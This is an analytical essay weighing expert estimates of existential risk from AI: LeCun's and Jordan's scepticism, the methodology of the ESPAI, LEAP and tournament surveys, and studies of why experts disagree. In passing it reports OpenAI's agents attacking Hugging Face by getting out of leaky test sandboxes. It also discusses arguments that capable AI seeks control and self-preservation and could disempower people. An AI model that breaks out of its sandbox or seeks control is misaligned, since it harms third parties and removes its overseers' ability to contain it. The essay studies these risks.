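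In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction crowds out the public's other concerns about AI. In experiments with 10,800 people, they showed participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate effects or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more in any case. This is strong evidence against the claim that one fear displaces the other among the public. The experiments provide little evidence about legislators and funders, who have limited time and money and may have to choose between the two concerns.

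The line between everyday harms and catastrophes is also less clear than either side tends to suggest. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts, who were consulted over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual, and that five still would with practical countermeasures. Those five included weapons and cyberattacks, as well as problems Gebru and Bender have warned about for years, such as inequality and unemployment, environmental harm and the concentration of power. The bar was fairly low, since a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and that would not threaten humanity's survival. Still, someone who works on these problems may be helping to prevent a disaster even if they never call the risk existential.

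Extinction talk can also cause direct harm. LeCun says that a small proportion of high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). He calls such fears "extremely destructive". This is a reason to word warnings carefully and not exaggerate, but it doesn't show that the warnings are false. If they were true, sparing people distress wouldn't be a good enough reason to withhold them.

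### LeCun's case against the danger itself

Of the three founders who shared the Turing Award, LeCun is the only one who isn't alarmed. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He also isn't troubled by the incidents of the summer of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He blamed the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where companies test their models, for being "leaky and horribly designed".

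This explanation is plausible and suggests that competent engineers could fix the problem, but it is less comforting than LeCun makes it sound. Stuart Russell warned about agents that do exactly what people ask in a way that nobody wanted. According to Forlini, an OpenAI safety researcher had said that same week that the labs' poor grasp of cybersecurity was one of the main reasons AI might do "great harm to the world". The researcher and LeCun agree about what is wrong, but LeCun is more confident that the companies will fix it before their models become good at finding smaller leaks.

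On October 12, 2026, LeCun told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction. According to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he argued that today's AI is not intelligent enough to control humanity and that developers can adjust language models so they don't give dangerous answers. He also argued that no superhuman system will appear suddenly, because AI improves gradually, in one field after another. With proper safety standards, he said, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft.

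The alarmed researchers mostly fear later systems, so few of them would dispute the first point. Samuel Marks would dispute the second, because he thinks existing methods can only "nudge" models. The main disagreement is over whether progress will stay gradual. If it does, engineers will have time to learn from small failures, but they may not if AI systems take over AI research, as Christiano expects.

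Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who spent much of his career at Berkeley, is nearly as dismissive. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026), an interview for Libération, Cerf asked him whether Jacob Coxon's fears were common among young researchers. "Not among researchers," Jordan said. He attributed them to naive 25-year-olds at the AI companies, many of whom "aren't really engineers". That description doesn't fit Coxon, who spent more than three years training models, and Jordan's claim is hard to reconcile with ESPAI, whose respondents were published researchers in many countries. Jordan is more convincing when he says that superintelligence is a term from science fiction and should not dominate public debate, since nobody has built one.

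### What language models lack

LeCun's most distinctive argument is that the language models behind chatbots will never reach human-level intelligence, because they learn mostly from text and have no reliable understanding of cause and effect in the physical world. At Brown University in April, he called the industry's bet that they will get there "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026).

He supports this with a calculation, which 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, sets out. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or word-sized pieces of text, which is nearly all the text publicly available online. At about three bytes each, 30 trillion tokens come to:

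30 trillion × 3 bytes = 90 terabytes

A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerve carries about two megabytes per second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

A small child has taken in about 115 terabytes of data through her eyes, roughly as much as the largest models get from internet text, and her data is about the physical world. The comparison shows how narrow text is as a source of experience. But the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much someone can learn from them. Most of what a child sees in one second is almost identical to what she saw the second before, whereas text is a compressed record of what other people have worked out. Children who are blind from birth receive almost none of this visual data and still grow up with normal intelligence. The argument also applies only to training on text,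 and current models are trained on images and video too.

Other researchers share LeCun's doubts about the current approach. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 76% thought that scaling it up was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. LeCun also has a financial interest in the question. After leaving Meta in November 2025, he founded AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build an alternative.

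LeCun's examples have held up fairly well. In January he pointed out that AI could pass the bar exam and write code, but that there were still no domestic robots (Fortune, 2026). In October he told an audience in Seoul that AI could prove theorems while robots struggled with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training, according to *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026). He also said that AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software.

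The exception looked much larger six weeks later, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20 that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer code and that independent mathematicians verified every step with several programs. The proof was not on the internet, so Claude could not have been parroting it. Bender and Gebru's older description no longer fits what the best models can do, though their complaints about bias, labour and corporate power did not depend on that description.

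The proof doesn't contradict LeCun, who had already made an exception for mathematics. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that it isn't a sign of AGI, because Alpöge guided the work for months and Claude could not have done it alone. But Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn of extinction from AI, as saying that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, which unfortunately includes making better AI.

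Yudkowsky's inference is uncertain, because AI research involves judgments that no proof-checker can verify. But it exposes a weakness in LeCun's position. Designing AI systems mainly takes skill in mathematics and software. Models that are original in those two fields but clumsy at everything else, including physical tasks such as laundry, may still be able to speed up the research that would make them less clumsy.

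An AI's physical clumsiness would matter more once it had got rid of people, because it would then need something else to run the power stations and chip factories. The lack of capable robots is therefore a good reason to doubt that human extinction is imminent, at least if caused by a system that aims to survive it. It gives less protection against disempowerment if Hinton is right that a system could get people to act for it.

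LeCun is also trying to build what he says AI lacks. AMI Labs is developing "world models", which predict how the physical world will change in response to an action, so that a system can plan a series of actions towards a goal. Hinton's argument that capable agents will seek control as a subgoal applies more directly to such a planner than to a program that predicts the next word. If AMI Labs succeeds, LeCun's confidence will have to rest on the safety standards rather than on what AI lacks.

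## Do the percentages measure what researchers believe?

LeCun says the danger is imaginary, but the median researcher in ESPAI gave it a 5% or 10% chance. If LeCun is right, the researchers may have been wrong. Critics of the survey offer another explanation, that the numbers don't reflect what researchers believe. The questions may have been leading, worried people may have been more willing to answer them, or people who had never thought of a probability may have had to invent one.

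### Leading questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round after reading the questions. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". To answer some of them, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

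The extinction questions don't assume that HLMI will exist, so a respondent who thought it impossible could answer zero. If that assumption had made respondents more alarmed, the general question, which includes it, should have produced the highest estimates. It produced the lowest mean, though its format may also have lowered the answers.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the survey and later regretted it. He objected to "baseless speculation about human extinction" that never specified how the extinction would happen. But specifying a mechanism would probably have raised the estimates, as it seems to have done in the loss-of-control version. A survey that described in detail how AI might kill everyone would be more leading than ESPAI.

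AI Impacts tried not to steer respondents. It kept the invitation vague, and half of the respondents got questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. AI Impacts says it had also tested the questions on people who said aloud what they thought each one meant. Its main reply to the charge that its questions were leading is that four wordings all produced medians of 5% or 10%.

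That reply is weaker than it looks, because all four wordings mention human extinction and ask for a percentage, so any bias from those two features would affect all four. AI researchers' answers also depend on wording. ESPAI asks half of its respondents for the year by which an event is, say, 50% likely to have happened, and asks the other half how likely it is to have happened by a given year. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 the first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away, even though the two formats are logically equivalent. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 round, reports similar effects on every prediction question. The team deals with this by averaging the two formats, but that doesn't show which is closer to what people believe.

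Critics also point to the survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which have both supported work on existential risk. Katja Grace replies that money for such surveys is easy to find, so her team has little reason to please a particular funder, and that it would be weird to spend $100,000 on payments that reduce bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that someone rigged the results, but not to the milder worry that funders and surveyors who all take existential risk seriously will choose to ask about it. The team's better safeguard was to register its 2023 analysis in advance and publish the anonymised data, so sceptics can look for tricks themselves.

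Dietterich is right that a poll is no substitute for a careful risk analysis in which people have to back up their predictions, but Grace wants the poll to test the common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The means ranged from 9% to 19% depending on the wording, which matters to anyone who quotes a single figure. But even with the wording that produced the least concern, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

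### The people who did not answer

Most of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited never took the survey. The UCL survey, which critics often prefer, heard from an even smaller share. O’Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire, including people whose answers they did not use. Here are both surveys on the same footing:

| | ESPAI, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
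|---|---|---|
| Invited | 18,459 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (17.7%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| In the final data | 2,778 (15.0%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

ESPAI's rate is ordinary for a survey of its size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but which predicted only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. An ordinary response rate can still hide a large bias, though. On the broad question, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. Suppose that none of the people who stayed silent would have done so, and then that all of them would have:

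Lowest: 15% × 47% ≈ 7%

Highest: 15% × 47% + 85% ≈ 92%

Without assumptions about the people who didn't respond, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7% to 92%. The range is even wider for the UCL finding that about 3% of researchers worry most about existential risk. Only about 126 people gave that answer, and 95,798 of those invited did not answer the question, so the share could be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%. Anyone who rejects ESPAI because most people didn't respond should reject the UCL survey for the same reason.

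Nobody believes the extremes. A more realistic worry is that the silent researchers were, say, half as likely as the respondents to give 10% or more:

15% × 47% + 85% × 23.5% ≈ 27%

More than a quarter of the field would then still see at least a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The median is more fragile. On the general question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome 5% or more. If fewer than about 49% of the silent would have done the same, the median for everyone invited would drop below 5%:

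15% × 58% + 85% × 48.6% ≈ 50%

A gap of nine or ten points between people who answer surveys and people who don't would not be unusual. So it is safer to say that a large minority of researchers see a serious risk than to say that the typical researcher puts it at 5%.

A higher response rate would not necessarily have helped. About 180 people came to the Harvard event, a talk in March 2026 by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose book is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, 129 of them (72%) filled in a survey that Soares had prepared with Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard. That response rate is nearly five times ESPAI's, but the respondents had selected themselves by coming to the talk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median near 50%, on nearly the same question as ESPAI's broad one,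 among the 89 people who also answered after the talk.

The comparison isn't exact, because Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. They also offered seven ranges to choose from instead of a blank box, and described the middle one as "roughly a coin flip". Their question about whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority allows a better comparison, because they copied it word for word from a well-known 2023 statement. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed. A 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates found about 40% agreement, and a 2023 poll of American voters found 70%. Opinion may have shifted by 2026, but most of the gap between 40% and 93% at the same university is probably due to who attended the talk.

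ESPAI is much less exposed to this problem, since AI Impacts chose whom to invite. The team also checked whether respondents were unusual by searching public sources for details of 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She guessed that the survey would attract junior people who get less email. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. But they gave much the same answers as everyone else, so having too few of them hardly changes the result.

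People in industry were also underrepresented, only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, but their median estimate was the same as that of academics. Women also responded less often, and they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Correcting for this would change the results very little, because women made up only about one in ten of both respondents and non-respondents. Researchers from Asia gave higher estimates of the risk and were somewhat less likely to respond, which would make the published figures slightly too low.

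Grace's strongest evidence comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median on the extinction questions was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Someone who can't remember ever thinking about a subject is unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey because they care about it. At the other end, 10.3% said they had thought about it "a great deal", a group that should include nearly all the professional AI safety researchers. Suppose that every one of them gave at least 10% on the broad question, and take them all out:

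(47% − 10.3%) / (100% − 10.3%) ≈ 41%

The Harvard study complicates the first of these checks. Everyone in the audience had chosen to attend, yet before the talk, people who knew little about the subject gave about the same estimates as people who knew a lot. The finding is shaky because only 16 of the 89 were newcomers, but someone new to a subject could plausibly still choose an event because its title alarms them. The check works for ESPAI only because the invitation contained nothing alarming.

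Some people may have left the survey because they discovered its subject only after opening it. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages before they had to answer a question, and only the third mentioned extinction, so Grace thinks most probably left before reaching it. Even if all 492 left because they found the idea absurd, and would have answered below 10%, the share answering 10% or more on the broad question would fall only from 47% to 40%.

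None of this can rule out a difference of opinion between people who look alike on paper. Two professors of the same age, with the same number of citations, may differ in that one enjoys speculating about the future and the other throws such emails away. Dietterich shows that some people refuse because of their views. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part a link where they could explain why. Only 12 did, out of tens of thousands, and two of them were trying to prevent consequences they expected from the research, such as long-term risks getting attention at the expense of "systemic problems". Grace says that opinion could account for something like 10% of refusals, though she thinks this unlikely. If all those people would have answered below 10%, and the rest of the silent resembled the respondents, the share would be:

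47% × (15% + 85% × 0.9) ≈ 43%

But the twelve people who explained why they declined are a poor guide to the rest. The checks also don't cover people who were never invited. Mitchell points out that AI Impacts leaves out the leading conferences on AI ethics, whose authors might well see the risks differently.

Self-selection probably inflated ESPAI's figures a little. The share of researchers giving at least 10% would fall below a quarter only if non-respondents were less than half as likely as respondents to give such an answer, and there is no sign of a gap that large.

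### Drop-outs

If the least worried respondents give up partway through the survey, the answers at the end will look too alarming. The question about general impact comes early, and every respondent who saw it had to answer it to continue. The extinction questions come near the end, and 95% of respondents reached them in 2023.

Grace worked out how much harm the missing 5% could do. Imagine 100 respondents in order from least to most worried. In the worst case, the 5 who leave early are the 5 least worried. Then suppose that the least worried 5% of those who remain skip the extinction question, which removes nearly 5 more. About 90 answers are left. The person in the middle of the original 100 has lost 10 people from below and none from above, so that person is now about 40th out of 90:

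40 / 90 ≈ 44%

Grace rounds this to the 45th percentile, meaning the true median would be the answer now ranked above 45% of the others. That answer is still 5%, because so many people chose exactly 5%.

Only about 5% of answers are missing, not the 10% she assumes in her worst case, because 95% of all respondents answered one of the extinction questions. The true median could therefore be no lower than about the 47th percentile of the answers given.

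The objection has more force against the 2022 round, which only 73% of respondents finished. If all the missing people were the least worried, the true median would be down at about the 31st percentile:

(50 − 27) / 73 ≈ 31%

People who left the 2022 survey early could well have given answers lower than 5%. But boredom is a likelier reason for leaving a long survey than disbelief in extinction, and the medians were the same in 2023, when hardly anyone left. The drop-outs are still a good reason to quote the 2023 figures instead of the 2022 ones.

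### Whether "5%" means 5%

Even a perfect sample would be little use if respondents didn't believe the numbers they gave. A commenter on *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers will put a number in a survey but that it isn't really "their" probability of catastrophe. Grace's best defence against the charge of self-selection strengthens this objection. If people who give a median of 5% have barely thought about the subject, they are less likely to be activists, but their answer is also less likely to be a considered belief.

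The 2025 post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* cites an experiment by the institute, which studies how well people predict events, to show that wording can change an estimate by a factor of 750,000. The experiment appeared in a 2023 report on a long-run forecasting tournament, which the institute introduced in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates who were members of the public rather than AI researchers. They came largely from Britain and the United States, according to Bridget Williams and the institute.

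When the graduates gave percentages, their median was 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten example probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in X in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

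Since 5% is 1 in 20 and 2% is 1 in 50, the changes were:

Any cause: 15,000,000 / 20 = 750,000

AI: 30,000,000 / 50 = 600,000

The famous factor of 750,000 is therefore for extinction in general. The factor for AI is slightly smaller, but equally hard to explain if these people had a definite probability in mind.

The institute changed both the format and the examples at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The format alone probably has some effect. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that people generally find "1 in 20" more worrying than "5%". Somebody who wants to express slight worry might therefore choose a smaller probability when writing it as "1 in X". But this effect seems too small to explain a factor of 600,000. The examples probably caused most of the difference, by suggesting that an unlikely event has a probability in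 the millionths.

The lower answers are no more believable than the higher ones. If the rate stayed constant, a 1-in-15-million chance of extinction over the 78 years to 2100 would mean humanity could expect to last more than a billion years. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years. The graduates can't have had good grounds for thinking humans would last a thousand times as long, even ignoring the risks from nuclear weapons and AI.

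More likely, most of them thought extinction improbable but had no number in mind, so they took one from the form. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute says that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero, but give an unlikely event too much weight when asked to think about it. If so, asking about extinction could itself push up the answers, and no choice of percentage question would avoid that.

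Grace gives several reasons to think ESPAI's respondents meant roughly what they wrote. Someone whose real guess was 0.0001%, but who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally write 0 or 1, not 5. If an answer of 5% really meant less than 1%, the many answers of 10% and 50% would also be hard to interpret. And she would expect people who have thought hard about the subject to have noticed the mistake and given lower estimates, but theirs are somewhat higher.

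The first of these arguments shows that people weren't rounding up a tiny number, but not that they had a number in mind at all. The college graduates also wrote 5% and 2%, which are too far from 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million to be roundings of them, and they abandoned those answers when the form changed. The third argument is better, but it is weakened by the fact that worried people think about the subject more. Her second argument is the most convincing, because confusion about very small numbers can't fully explain a survey in which many people write 10% or more.

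Grace also points out that, to her knowledge, nobody has observed so large an effect again, and that AI researchers have more mathematical training than the public. About 200 respondents to the 2023 survey still said that an event would become less likely to have happened as the years went by, which is impossible, but the great majority avoided that mistake. When AI Impacts changed the format of its questions about dates, researchers' answers changed by a factor of two, which is tiny compared with 600,000. This is encouraging, but it isn't proof, because estimating dates is different from estimating very small probabilities.

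No published experiment has put the "1 in X" question to AI researchers. In a reply to the *Major flaw* post, one of the people behind the institute's expert panel wrote that the result reflects the difficulty of measuring low probabilities more than a general problem with wording, and that the panel would include tests of both. Until those results are available, ESPAI's 5% is best taken to mean "unlikely, but too likely to ignore". Although it is good evidence that researchers don't consider the idea absurd, it is poor evidence that they would choose 5% over 1%.

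### Which event they had in mind

ESPAI's extinction questions also cover severe disempowerment, so when the combined median is 5%, the median for extinction alone could be anywhere from 0% to 5%.

Grace chose this wording to include outcomes that would effectively end humanity even if some people survived. That is a sensible choice for a survey about existential risk. The objection applies mainly to people who report the result as a risk of extinction.

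But some respondents may also have counted milder outcomes as "disempowerment". Elsewhere in the survey, 47% of respondents said that substantial or extreme concern was warranted about a scenario in which the automation of nearly all labour leaves most people economically powerless. A respondent thinking of that scenario might have counted it as severe disempowerment of the human species, even though a government could in principle reverse it by redistributing money. The word "permanent" should have excluded such cases, but nobody knows how carefully respondents read it.

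Grace and colleagues note that answers to the general question about "extremely bad" outcomes were close to those on the extinction questions. They think this might mean that most of the terrible outcomes respondents imagined were extinction or something equally severe. The similarity is weak evidence for this, because different disasters can have similar probabilities. It also doesn't show whether respondents had extinction or disempowerment in mind.

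### A survey that could settle it

AI Impacts could resolve much of this for roughly twice what it spent on payments in 2023. Grace has suggested paying some people much more than $50 and measuring how much that changes the results. The team could draw 500 names at random from its list, offer each person $250, and keep following up until 400 had answered. That would cost $100,000, about as much as 2,000 payments of $50. Nobody knows whether $250 would be enough to reach a response rate of 80%, but if it were, and 47% again gave at least a 10% chance, the silent would matter far less:

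Lowest: 80% × 47% ≈ 38%

Highest: 80% × 47% + 20% ≈ 58%

A sample of only 400 people would add about five points of random error in each direction, but the range would still be far narrower than 7–92%. AI Impacts could also compare these 400 with the people who answered for $50. If the two groups gave similar answers, reluctance to answer surveys has little to do with views on extinction.

Testing the format takes more people but doesn't need a high response rate, since the team can randomly assign different questions to the people who respond. About 2,400 respondents in the ordinary survey would make four groups of 600. Two groups would give percentages and two would answer in the form "1 in X". In each pair, one group would first see examples of other probabilities. If all four medians were near 5%, the figure would deserve much more trust. If the median were much lower only in the groups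 that saw examples, the next step would be to vary the examples, because a list full of events like being struck by lightning or becoming president may mislead people as badly as having no list.

Surveys should ask every respondent for separate probabilities of extinction and of permanent disempowerment without extinction, and should say whether losing one's economic power counts as disempowerment. Respondents should also be able to tick "I have no estimate". If half of them did, the median would describe only the other half. Some respondents should answer the same questions again a month later. An answer of 5% both times probably reflects a belief worth reporting, unlike a 5% that becomes 0.01%.

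## Which experts to ask, and how well they have forecast so far

AI Impacts asked people who build AI. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have no particular skill at forecasting, and may know little about the politics and economics that will shape the outcome. Other teams have asked economists, policy researchers, specialists in existential risk, and people with a record of good forecasts. These groups' median answers range from less than 1% to 25%, partly because the questions differ.

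### The Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other causes. Some were experts on those subjects, and the rest were superforecasters, people whose predictions in earlier tournaments had been unusually accurate. Their record covered only events up to two years ahead.

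Participants first forecast alone, then in teams with others from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's reasoning. Because nobody could collect a prize in 2100 for correctly predicting extinction, the institute instead offered bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and correctly predicting other participants' answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI expert put it at 3%, and the median expert on existential risk in general put it at 4.75%. Individual answers varied far more than these medians. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

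The institute had hoped that the two sides would learn from each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Several participants later blamed the format. One recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, hastily written notes, and replies that took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters. A better format might have changed more minds, but the sceptics remained sceptical after months of exposure to the arguments for alarm.

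Neither group is obviously a better guide. Among the experts, 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Members of that movement try to do as much good as they can and often count AI among the greatest threats. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics, which suggests that general pessimism played a part, since knowing about neural networks doesn't help anyone estimate the chance of nuclear war.

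Superforecasters usually start from how often something has happened before. This works well for elections but much less well for the arrival of machines more intelligent than people, because that has never happened.

### A panel that answers every month

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys a panel every month and is due to run for three years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, of whom 97 worked at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. Fifty-eight superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public also took part. Fewer than a quarter of LEAP's experts were computer scientists, so "expert" means something different here than in ESPAI. The economists and policy researchers may know more about how governments would respond to a dangerous system, but probably know less about whether engineers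 could control it.

In May and June 2026, LEAP surveyed experts about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work.

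| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether an existential disaster would happen, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a smaller disaster by 2050, defined as an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage.

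The 10% is not directly comparable with ESPAI's median of 5%, because a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity need not be existential. LEAP's definition also excludes a permanent loss of control in which most people survive.

Combining the two scenarios into one overall estimate requires the probability of rapid progress, and LEAP's only apparent figure for it is disputed. In 2025 the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world of 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario. The pseudonymous blogger titotal pointed out that LEAP had asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" when looking back in 2030, and had never asked for the probability itself.

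The answers to those two questions can be very different. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening. She expects 85% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 20% to say "rapid" even if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the share choosing "rapid" is:

23% × 85% + 77% × 20% ≈ 35%

An expert who answered 23% to the question actually asked might therefore think rapid progress much less likely than 23%. But some panellists probably misread the question. One superforecaster admitted that he had, and nobody can tell which question the others were answering.

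The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers who run LEAP, defended the question because the institute can score the answers in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". He also said that the report's main findings did not depend on it. Titotal accepted both points but would also have asked for the experts' own probabilities, which are what most readers want to know. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, objects that even the slow scenario has robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by 2030, so a panellist who expected less had no suitable option.

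The disputed number makes less difference to the risk estimate than one might expect. If the two scenarios were the only possibilities, a 23% chance of rapid progress would give a risk by 2100 of 3.8%, and a 10% chance would give 2.8%:

23% × 10% + 77% × 2% ≈ 3.8%

10% × 10% + 90% × 2% = 2.8%

This is only a rough calculation, because LEAP also had a moderate scenario, and combining medians doesn't give the median of people's combined estimates.

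The panel's expectations about AI itself have risen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026, 53% of experts thought AI in 2040 would most likely rank as a "technology of the century", like electricity, up from 38% nine months earlier. LEAP also asked about artificial general intelligence, defined for this question as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

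Coxon and Christiano warned a few months later about the next few years. LEAP's experts gave only a one-in-four chance that such AI would arrive by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century.

### People who work on the danger

People who work on existential risk for a living give much higher figures. In February 2026, the organisers of an invitation-only summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Nine gave 70% or more, and the lowest answer was 5%.

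The question didn't mention AI, so the answers also cover the risks from nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Some respondents thought disempowerment was much more likely than extinction. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that people would permanently lose control, though he thought that future might not be bad.

The figures are high mainly because people rarely devote their careers to a danger they consider negligible. ESPAI's answers show how strong this effect could be. At least a quarter of the researchers who answered its broad question gave 19% or more. If a summit invited only people from that quarter, its median would be at least 19%, even if they knew nothing their colleagues didn't.

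A critic of the survey said that the organisers invite people partly because they share a set of ideas, then recommend essays by prominent members of the same group and poll the attendees. One of the organisers replied that many attendees had probably made up their minds beforehand. That is likely, but it doesn't address the complaint about who gets invited.

People who already worry about the danger are more likely to work on it, which explains why the figure is high but doesn't show that it is wrong. If the danger were real, the people who understood it best might well choose to work on it.

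### Knowledge and concern

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) tested whether people who know more about AI safety worry more. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom had been fellows on the same Cambridge programme as Field.

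Their opinions fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. Still, 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and that majority must have included many people who thought the risks were overstated.

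Field also asked how well people knew terms such as instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying in operation, whatever their final aims. Hinton's argument that a capable agent will seek control is an example. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of the idea, but in his detailed results, 21% knew it well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had at most heard the name.

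People who knew the term were less likely to think that others overstate the risks, but the link was weak. The correlation was −0.23, on a scale where zero means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in opinion that goes with familiarity:

0.23² ≈ 5%

Even this 5% may come mostly from the safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and are also much more worried. On a scale from 1 to 5, their agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. Because this small group differs so much on both questions, it could produce most of the correlation even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else.

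Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, teaching people the arguments should make them more concerned. He tested this by randomly giving each participant one of four short texts. One was an essay by Stuart Russell on alignment, two were other warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Five minutes of reading also teaches people much less than studying the subject would.

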